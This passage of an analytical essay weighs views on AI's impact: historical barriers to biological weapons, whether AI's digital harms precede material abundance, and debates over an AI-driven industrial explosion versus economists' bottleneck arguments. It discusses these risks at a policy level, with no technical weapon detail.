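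Her interviewer worried that the next group might have a better manager. A better manager might succeed if past groups failed because of the kind of people who join cults or serve dictators, but would face much the same trouble if secrecy itself was the cause. A lone attacker doesn't have to keep secrets within a team, but has no colleagues to learn from. An AI model that could act as a competent colleague would therefore help secret projects more than open ones, whose members can already ask each other.

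Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult from pursuing biological weapons. He counts only one other known attempt of this kind outside a government, the anthrax letters of 2001. Their apparent sender, Bruce Ivins, had the practical experience that Aum's staff lacked. The two cases fit the view that skill matters more than money, but they fit less well with the claim that an attacker needs a team, because Ivins apparently managed without one.

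### Why attackers choose other weapons

Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for a series of essays. They told her that biological attacks are rare partly because the weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera explains that an attacker cannot time or aim a virus and would struggle to hide a programme to vaccinate his own side. Bombs, guns, chemicals and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI also makes those attacks easier to plan, so she thinks it has not yet given attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

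This argument works best for groups with political aims, which want to hit a chosen enemy at a chosen time, and poorly for people who want to kill indiscriminately, since a weapon that spreads out of control may suit them. Aum spent six years on biological weapons even though it could make sarin. Olvera herself acknowledges that new kinds of attackers could appear, for instance if economic upheaval leaves more people desperate.

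Official warnings may also affect whether terrorists pursue biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his organisation had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, suspected that such talk was a trick to make terrorists waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to emphasise how difficult the weapons are to make instead.

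Practitioners who agree that the work is hard disagree widely about how hard it is, and therefore about the level of risk. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Each started with the number of trained people and removed those who lacked a particular skill, the equipment or the opportunity. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and thought that adding private companies could multiply the figure by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians, but excluded far more of them and arrived at 40 to 70. They differed mainly over the difficulty of one technical stage and over whether colleagues would notice secret work in a laboratory. Even without private companies, Sharkey's estimate is at least 85 times Montague's.

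### Military weapons and terrorist weapons

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California who also reviewed the book, objects that it never makes clear what counts as success. An army wants a weapon that it can aim, that works on schedule and that spares its own troops, but someone who only wants mass death needs none of this. Hymans infers from the American and Soviet cases that a weapon of mass death may be easier to make than one fit for a battlefield. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet the book treats the Soviet anthrax weapon as unfinished for years afterwards.

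Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon in a footnote, as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three programmes failed. She regards Sverdlovsk as an accident with an agent still in development, and says that an agent alone is not a weapon.

Her reply clarifies the definition but doesn't answer most of the objection, because an unfinished weapon could still have killed a great many people. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a state facility, so the case does not show that a small group could do the same, but it does show that some of the effort in state programmes went into requirements a terrorist could skip. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, removing steps helps weak actors most. The years and billions in her table therefore probably overstate what a terrorist would need,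 though nobody knows by how much.

Whether the smaller programmes succeeded also depends on the standard used. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did what its leaders mainly asked of it, which was to supply poisons for assassination. It failed only if judged against a larger goal that they had not set.

Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, doubts that the Soviet programme is a fair test of genetic engineering. It suffered from so much political interference, secrecy and bad management that he wonders how it produced anything useful. Its failure to build weapons from engineered pathogens could be due to these problems or to the difficulty of the biology.

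### What the historical record leaves out

The five programmes are a small, non-random sample. Researchers know about Aum because the police arrested its members, and about the Soviet programme largely because the state collapsed and its scientists began to talk. A government that had built a biological weapon and kept it secret would not appear in the table. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that US intelligence has a weak record of estimating biological weapons programmes, so undiscovered successes are possible.

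This bias matters more for governments than for terrorists. A state may keep a weapon in reserve for decades, but a group that wants to kill people will probably use what it has made, and the attack will become known. The terrorist attempts missing from the record are more likely to be failures that ended before anyone noticed, which would strengthen her case. The larger problem with the terrorist evidence is that it is old. Aum's programme ended in the 1990s, long before CRISPR or chatbots.

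Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the book's argument would still hold after CRISPR. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered in the later interview that scientists were still learning how to use CRISPR ten years after its invention, despite early alarm about designer babies and new weapons. She recommends comparing past predictions about technologies with what happened. Such comparisons can also show that sceptics were wrong. Her interviewer replied that the International Energy Agency had repeatedly expected the price of solar power to stop falling, but it had kept falling.

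Forecasters have tended to expect change too soon, which is a good reason to doubt any particular date, but their failed predictions do not show that skill will always be necessary. She also says that new laboratory kits create new problems, which scientists solve by asking colleagues. Unlike those earlier tools, an AI model can itself discuss what went wrong.

She does not claim that the barrier is permanent. When Montgomery suggested letting hostile groups waste their efforts on such a difficult weapon, she answered that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". According to the book, expertise will remain critical unless technology makes living material predictable and lets scientists move easily from one organism to another. But she doubts that a machine could learn to recognise healthy cells the way an experienced biologist does.

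Olvera's practitioners are less sure. Even the most sceptical expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise transferable. Today's automated laboratories are far from that, because experts must recalibrate them for each new kind of work.

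## The view that digital harms will come before material abundance

Somebody has to design, build and install the laboratory robots that Olvera's practitioners expect, whereas a better AI model can reach millions of users on the day its developer releases it. A third view starts from this difference in speed and concerns the order in which AI's effects arrive. It has three premises:

1. AI improves fastest at work that people can do and check on a computer.
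2. Some serious harms need only work of that kind.
3. Material abundance needs factories, energy, materials and physical trials, which grow more slowly.

If all three are true, the world may face new dangers before it has the abundance that AI's supporters promised. Someone can hold this view and still expect abundance to come eventually and outweigh the harms.

The main reason for the first premise is that digital work gets fast feedback. A computer can run a program or check a mathematical proof within seconds, so developers can train an AI model on enormous numbers of attempts and tell at once which ones worked. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler compares writing code and proving it correct to playing the board game Go, because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. Developers cannot score a proposed alloy this way until someone has made and tested it.

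Cost is another reason to expect AI's digital effects before its physical ones. In the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of machinery, and that robots improve more slowly than AI models. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical work, regardless of how much thought the work takes, because someone has to be in the room. Even by that definition, much work is digital, since 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

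The second premise is plainly true of fraud, but people dispute whether anyone could cause harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic through computers alone.

### Why new technology may come before new factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a sequence that fits the argument. They expect a "technology explosion", in which AI speeds up research enough for the world to make a century of progress in under ten years, followed by an industrial explosion.

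Their argument for the first stage is that research effort would grow extremely fast. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

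They acknowledge that research also needs equipment and experiments, and that some experiments, such as drug trials, cannot be sped up. To allow for these delays, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. But this allowance is a rough guess, and extra thinking cannot replace a missing trial when the trial is what limits progress.

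MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average, so the slowest field does not hold it back. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply the whole century of progress even if medicine made none. They expect some progress in medicine too, because AI could plan better experiments and learn more from existing data. But their reply supports the third premise, because it means that a century of progress could happen while the supply of homes, medicines and electricity hardly changed.

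The industrial explosion cannot begin until robots can replace almost all skilled manual labour. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they thought it was improving rapidly. People would have to help build the first capable robots, so growth would start gradually. After that, output could double every few years or even every few months.

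MacAskill and Moorhouse think the technology explosion alone could cause most of the dangers they list, including new biological weapons, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, mass persuasion, and the seizure of a government by whoever controls the most capable AI. But several of these dangers also require industry. Factories have to build the drones, and a thousandfold increase in nuclear warheads would take a far larger industrial base than today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest examples of early dangers mainly require computers and existing power. AI could damage public reasoning before anyone knows how to govern it, and people who already run a country or an AI company could use AI to make their control permanent well before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

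The paper also describes a delay that the three premises leave out: people and institutions would not speed up along with technology. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of change while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Governments could therefore face new digital dangers before agreeing on rules for them.

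### What slows the benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei treats intelligence as one of several inputs, which adds little when something else is the limiting factor. He proposes asking how much a given task would gain from more intelligence, and calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence".

He lists five factors that can limit those returns. Some experiments take a fixed time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where even brilliant theorists cannot choose between theories without results from a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow many projects, and physics sets absolute limits.

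Over a longer period, Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He writes that the key question is "how fast it all happens and in what order". For biology, he guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen within five to ten years of "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can carry out long tasks through a computer by itself. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because researchers have to learn from one experiment before they design the next. He is less confident about economic growth, and describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario".

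In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says this same level of AI is the one that raises concerns for civilisation. On his account, then, the serious dangers begin when powerful AI arrives, and the main medical benefits follow over the next five to ten years. Part of this gap arises because he dates the dangers from when harm becomes possible, but dates the benefits by large achievements, such as eliminating most cancer. The first benefits would come sooner, since he thinks a drug that works very well could go through the whole process in about a year.

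In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that even superintelligence would produce explosive growth. He argues that growth is limited by the ability to build real objects. An AI model may design a better mousetrap, but somebody still has to make it. He thinks the rise of companies such as Google and Meta has misled people about this limit. Software can reach more users without new factories, whereas manufacturers run into diminishing returns much earlier.

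Fukuyama expects fast growth to exhaust land, water, energy and almost everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. They say that human energy use equals only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that people have hardly ever used up a valuable mineral. Their case is stronger on the ultimate limit to growth. But sunlight adds nothing to the energy supply until people make and install solar panels, so growth could still be slow in the early years.

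His second reason is that designers learn by trial and error, and he claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. That claim is too strong. Fukuyama himself praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has spared biologists much laboratory measurement. Better simulation can reduce the number of physical trials, even if some will always be needed.

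Fukuyama's political argument is more convincing. An engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that AI could soon provide clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, workers fear for their jobs, and businesses object to having the streets dug up. In some cities armed gangs profit from reselling scarce water. Cheap robots could weaken the objections about cost, but the gangs would still have a reason to keep water scarce.

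Drexler expects AI to break many bottlenecks that now seem binding, because it can replace whole processes and bypass inflexible organisations. If he is right, the third premise is true only for a while, and how long the dangerous period lasts depends on how fast physical output grows. Suppose abundance means ten times today's output. Reaching that level would take 67 years at 3.5% annual growth, which is roughly the usual global rate. It would take about 13 years at 20%, and a little over three if output doubled every year.

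### Comparing like with like

The argument compares digital harms with physical benefits, which is uneven, because some benefits are digital and some harms are physical.

| | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Fraud, cyberattack, manipulation, surveillance | Software, tutoring, fact-checking, security fixes |
| Physical | Biological weapons, drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals | Medicines, housing, energy, machines |

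If timing depended only on the need for physical work, everything in the top row would come early and everything in the bottom row would come late, so harms would not generally come before benefits.

Some digital benefits have already arrived. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, writes that anyone who can describe a digital product in ordinary language can now get an AI model to build it. Kirgis also points out that AI makes fraudulent emails harder to spot by removing the bad writing that used to give them away. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think AI will probably improve public reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

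Part of the argument still holds after this correction. Digital services such as free tutoring don't provide housing, so there would still be years without material abundance, although people would have cheap software and advice in the meantime. Some digital benefits also depend on physical resources. Kording and Marinescu argue that better teaching materials help pupils only up to a point, because pupils also need teachers and classrooms. School districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse than others.

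Benefits also need more cooperation than harms do. A security fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 hospitals, and AI finds the flaw and its repair on the same day. If 95% install the repair within a week, 50 hospitals remain open to attack. Similarly, a medicine needs regulators' approval and patients' consent, while a criminal ignores the law. The human constraints Amodei describes therefore tend to slow benefits more than harms. Attackers still have to avoid the police, though, and a software company can use AI to find flaws before it releases a product.

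Some physical harms may need far less material than abundance does. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. This covers only the drones' volume, not the factories or the difficulty of getting each drone to its target. Still, housing, power and medicine for everyone would take vastly more material.

The timing also depends on whether the defence is digital or physical. Programmers can fix a software flaw with more software, so AI can speed up both attack and defence. Defence against an engineered disease needs physical goods, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights in buildings. An attacker who already had a laboratory could use better advice immediately, while defenders waited for manufacturers and installers. The dangerous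 period could therefore last longer for biology than for computer security, if AI does help attackers with the physical work. In general, a harm is most likely to come first when the attack can be small but the remedy has to reach a whole population.

### Displaced workers and the price of goods

The order matters to people who lose income to AI before it makes goods cheaper. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $3,000 a month and spends all of it, including $150 on software, entertainment and advice. AI makes those services free, but competition from AI also cuts her pay by 20%, to $2,400. She still needs $2,850 for rent, food and everything else, so she is $450 a month short.

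Kording and Marinescu model how wages could fall in this way, with AI taking over computer-based tasks first and pushing people towards physical work. In their baseline simulation, wages rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into the remaining jobs. The later fall depends on their assumptions. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of computer-based work. In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people employed in computer-based work falls, so a fall in that share would be a warning sign.

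Kording and Marinescu suggest slowing automation while investing in physical capital, such as machines and buildings, which makes people in physical jobs more productive and so supports their wages. This investment could also ease the shortage of goods. Cash payments would help the bookkeeper pay her rent but would not add to the supply of homes, and Fukuyama thinks the economy already has too much money for the goods available. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if wages make up a shrinking share of income, most of the gains from growth will go to the owners of capital and land, unless governments redistribute them.

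### What states would have reason to fight over

Abundant intelligence would also make the inputs that are still scarce more valuable to governments. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that factories, laboratories and test ranges will decide military advantage once intelligence is abundant. A brilliant missile design is of little use to a country that cannot manufacture it. He wants the United States to invest in adaptable factories now, and to keep industry ready by steadily ordering large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons. Rivals who reason the same way would compete for minerals, energy and machinery, and might use them for weapons before civilians saw much benefit.

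MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever leads in technology could make the lead permanent by buying up minerals and the best sites for power generation before others recognise their value. They also describe how a nuclear state that feared its rivals would develop an effective missile defence might start a war while its own weapons could still get through.

They think greater wealth would make such gambles less likely, because richer societies spend more on safety and seem less prone to war. People would therefore handle AI's catastrophic risks more cautiously if AI had already produced much of its wealth. If digital harms came before abundance, societies would face those risks without that wealth. Amodei is less confident in this effect. He calls the trend from economic development to peace and democracy very loose, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace.

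Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that the prospect of abundance could reduce conflict before abundance arrives. He assumes that each doubling of resources is worth about the same to its recipient, so value rises with the logarithm of the quantity. Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources. They can share future growth equally, or one of them can try to take 90% of the total. Drexler considers 50% growth and thousandfold growth. The values, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

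| Growth in total resources | Gain from sharing equally | Extra gain from taking 90% | Chance of success that would justify trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | Any |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.59 | Above 41% |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 0.59 | Above 92% |

The last column assumes that a state that tries to take 90% and fails keeps what it has today. Real wars destroy things, so the true thresholds would be higher. The extra gain from taking 90% is the same in every row, but with thousandfold growth a state would risk far more to get it, since even the state that ended up with 10% would be 200 times richer than it is now. Drexler thinks the real effect is stronger than the logarithm implies, because most people care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a future fortune.

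The argument requires leaders to understand the prospect in advance and to treat it as one large decision. Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions is different. If growth came in steps of 50%, states would face the choice in the second row of the table about 17 times before they reached a thousandfold increase, and each time the extra gain from taking 90% would exceed the gain from sharing. The third premise implies gradual growth like this, at least at first. The slower the factories grow, the less the prospect of abundance restrains states, unless they agree at the start how to divide the whole gain.

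MacAskill and Moorhouse think states could agree to share future power and resources only while nobody knows who will lead. During that time, a guaranteed 20% share is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one state has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to share. The best time to agree may therefore be the early period, when digital dangers are growing and abundance is still only a forecast.

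Drexler also accepts that abundance does not solve the security problem. A state may care about having more power than its rival however rich both become, and it may see the rival's defences as preparation for an attack. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that lasting cooperation also needs weapons that can defend but not attack, and ways for states to verify that others are not about to strike.

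The prospect of abundance encourages restraint only in states that trust they will get a share. A state that fears exclusion would make a different calculation from the one in the table. If its rival could take everything and keep it permanently, the state would be choosing between a share of a vast total and nothing, so a larger total would give it more reason to fight.

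## The view that physical limits will soon give way

If AI brings digital dangers before material abundance, the length of the gap depends on how soon AI can also do physical work. Some researchers expect the gap to be short. They think physical production grows slowly today mainly because it needs human workers, and the workforce can't expand quickly. A company that buys twice as many machines must also find people to run them. If robots could do that work and also build more robots, production could grow as fast as the robots could copy themselves.

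### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note they call rough. In the first, AI directs human workers. A builder might wear a camera and a microphone so that an AI model can watch him work and tell him what to do next, while other models plan deliveries and coordinate the site. This needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI overtakes people at office work. They estimate that each worker would produce about twice as much, better management would triple output, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round to about tenfold. In a forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, they suggest this could take only a few years.

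In the second stage, AI designs and operates robots that gradually replace the human workers. People keep the jobs they still do better until robots can do everything involved in making robots, including mining, smelting, machining and construction. Robots then build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. This would take a whole network of factories, not a single robot that copies itself, and many of the machines in the network would look nothing like people.

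The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger objects. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be faster still because small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce more quickly than large ones. This stage is the most speculative, but the case for a short wait doesn't depend on it.

The second stage does require AI that can control machinery as well as people control their bodies. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will lead to this. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks that robots have lacked competent control rather than good hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years. People have used remote manipulators on radioactive material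 since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a two-fingered hook.

These examples show that crude hands can do a great deal when a person controls them, but not that an AI model good at office work could replace that person. Binder bases that further claim on the spatial reasoning needed for some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, and on recent robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He also says that current AI is not close to AGI.

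### How fast the first robots could multiply

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automatic factories could double it in about a year. They calculate this in two ways, one of which compares what manufacturers own with what they produce. In 2022, US manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produced about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would have doubled their buildings and equipment in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut the time to a year or less.

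In their other calculation, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as an average labourer. It would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist, and a fast-growing robot industry would have to build new ones quickly. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing the engineers and managers with cheap AI halves it. They trust this method less. After both calculations, they describe the likely range as a few years rather than months or decades, so the one-year figure is at the fast end of their range.

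Binder uses more detailed data, drawing on US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and related tables of the equipment each industry holds. He calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced every worker and all output went into expansion, with no new technology. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment because there are no workers to staff extra factories. If people still consumed half the output of an automated economy, output would double every 20 months.

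The agreement between the two studies is less impressive than it looks, because both infer growth from the output of existing American equipment. Both results also describe an economy in which workers have already been replaced. Binder expects total production to take several years to double when starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors in robots would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

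Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks the world could produce that much within a decade or so of full automation. Even if he is right, several years could pass between the first serious digital dangers and widespread abundance.

### What doubling times mean

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten times as long as doubling.

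| Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 20 years (about today's rate for the world economy) | 200 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks |

Robot numbers would also grow from a small base. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so even a thousandfold increase would leave fewer robots than US workers.

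The table uses a constant doubling time, but Davidson and Hadshar expect doublings to speed up. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and robots that are twice as easy to make can multiply twice as fast. Judging from other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and the thousandfold increase arrives after about 5.4 years instead of ten.

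If the same pattern continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so something must stop it. Davidson and Hadshar expect the final limit to be energy. They think the number of robots might double in days or weeks before reaching that limit, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions and rats in about six weeks.

### Working out what robots could build

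In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation calls such comparisons with animals weak evidence. Fruit flies prove that something physical can double in days, but not that factories can. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes a method with three steps:

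1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, for instance how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and which machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

An analyst can then vary the assumptions in the second step and see how much the answer changes. The method can also narrow our uncertainty about superintelligence. If a billion AI workers no better than top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too.

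Epoch AI points out that calculations of this kind have succeeded before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose examples that succeeded, and the 41-year gap also shows that proving something is feasible does little to help predict when it will happen.

Binder's work on solar power is the only public example Epoch AI could think of that combines such engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it, which limits how fast an economy running on that system can grow. Today's large solar installations take about a year, largely because their panels have to survive outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubled every few months, most panels would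 be new anyway, so Binder designs light ones that last only one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, his system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. After he adds the factories and the delays in building and transport, its shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

The design depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. If it worked, power generation would no longer be the slowest part of the loop. Binder thinks the limit could then be robots, vehicles or computer chips, which need long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

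One reader of Binder's earlier post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, thought chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automatic economy needs, and that building more capacity could compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail. His reply doesn't rule out a chip bottleneck, because the supply of a cheap input can still be hard to expand. If robots cannot run without chips, a chip shortage stops robot production even if chips normally cost little.

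### The economists' reply

Many economists who expect slower growth base their argument on shortages like this. Suppose output depends equally on thinking (T) and physical capital such as machines and buildings (K), and that each starts at 1. The value of extra thinking depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is 2TK/(T + K). If it is 1, output is the square root of T × K.

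| Thinking | Physical capital | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With fixed capital and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking only doubles output. With an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold rise in thinking raises output tenfold. An elasticity of 0.5 would also undermine the first stage of the industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar expect a tenfold gain from directing workers better, but those workers would at first share today's machines.

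The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls bottlenecks "weak links". Computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. People now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as they could have in the early 1970s, but the economy has grown far less than that. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones expects AI itself to keep improving very rapidly, but doubts how much the rest of the economy will gain from it in the medium term.

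Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this idea into a forecast in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, people or machines can do each task in the economy, but production needs all of the tasks. Machines improve much faster than people, so growth comes mainly from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even though existing machines kept improving. Jones and Tonetti project that growth will accelerate slowly, making output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. A summary of their talk from Princeton BCF (2026), a finance centre at Princeton University, describes the result as possible explosive growth after a 75-year delay.

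Jones and Tonetti warn that these numbers are very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates, and they call these estimates the weak link in their results.

### When capital stops being fixed

People who expect an industrial explosion can accept the formula but reject the assumption that capital is fixed, since it is fixed only until AI can build more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited thinking, output is twice the amount of capital, so output doubles whenever capital does. If robots can double all the necessary capital in a year, the economists' formula gives explosive growth. Binder concludes in his first post that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

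Binder also argues that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not limit production for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects that engineers would have found a way to automate the last task by then. The 20-fold figure holds only if displaced workers can do whatever work is left. If that work were maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, most of the workers would need long training.

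In the formal model of *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour can remain necessary even with unlimited computing power if machines cannot do some essential physical task at any price. If computing power is limited, human labour can remain necessary even if machines can do the task, but only at a high price. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few, and the speed of automation matters more.

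*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the personal blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Jones uses a century of data to put the rate of automation at about 2% a year. If machines took over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving those tasks would take about 35 years. The post objects that this underestimates how general-purpose AI will be. Each earlier machine did one kind of work, so automating another kind meant inventing another machine. An AI model that could learn any job would take over tasks far faster than the historical rate. But that rate would still be a good guide if every new physical task continued to take years of engineering.

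Neither side's evidence can yet settle whether physical limits will soon give way. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### How long adoption takes

Technology that works can still take decades to change an economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* and the essays that followed it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four steps. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In a talk also called *AI as Normal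 Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a precedent. It took decades because owners gained most only after they had rearranged their buildings and work around electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI may keep improving, but they argue that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI model cannot remove them by improving its own design. They decline to predict what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is today, including in the period that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder describe.

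Binder answers that slow adoption can at worst delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of adoption a rounding error compared with that uncertainty. He also expects AI workers to fit into companies much as skilled employees do, without the rebuilding that cars or trains required. He doesn't think regulation would stop the robots everywhere, because a country that banned them would fall behind one that allowed them.

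The reply works as a forecast of whether growth will come, but it matters less for whether harms come before benefits. Digital dangers can begin before AGI, and a delay of a few years in building homes and hospitals would lengthen the period of danger by as much. New robot factories could avoid some of the delay because they would have no established practices to change, but they would still need land, permits and power.

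### What faster growth would mean for misuse

An economy that could build almost anything could also build weapons. Binder argues that an automatic economy would outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones, with no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers. A small country with robots could become stronger than a populous one without them. A two-year lead means four times the production if output doubles every year, and 256 times if it doubles every three months. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

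Governments could also use these weapons against their own people. Rulers have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, which gives citizens some power over them. Binder compares a fully automatic state to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its population.

Terrorists would gain in a different way. Cheap, capable robots could supply the practical skill that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo lacked and take the place of the trusted colleagues they could not find. Self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and machines carry them out, might do the same for biology, and equipment would cost less. But an individual with a household robot would still not have a uranium enrichment plant, even if his government could build many. The physical limits on individuals would increasingly depend on what sellers and governments allowed them to have, and less on scarcity.

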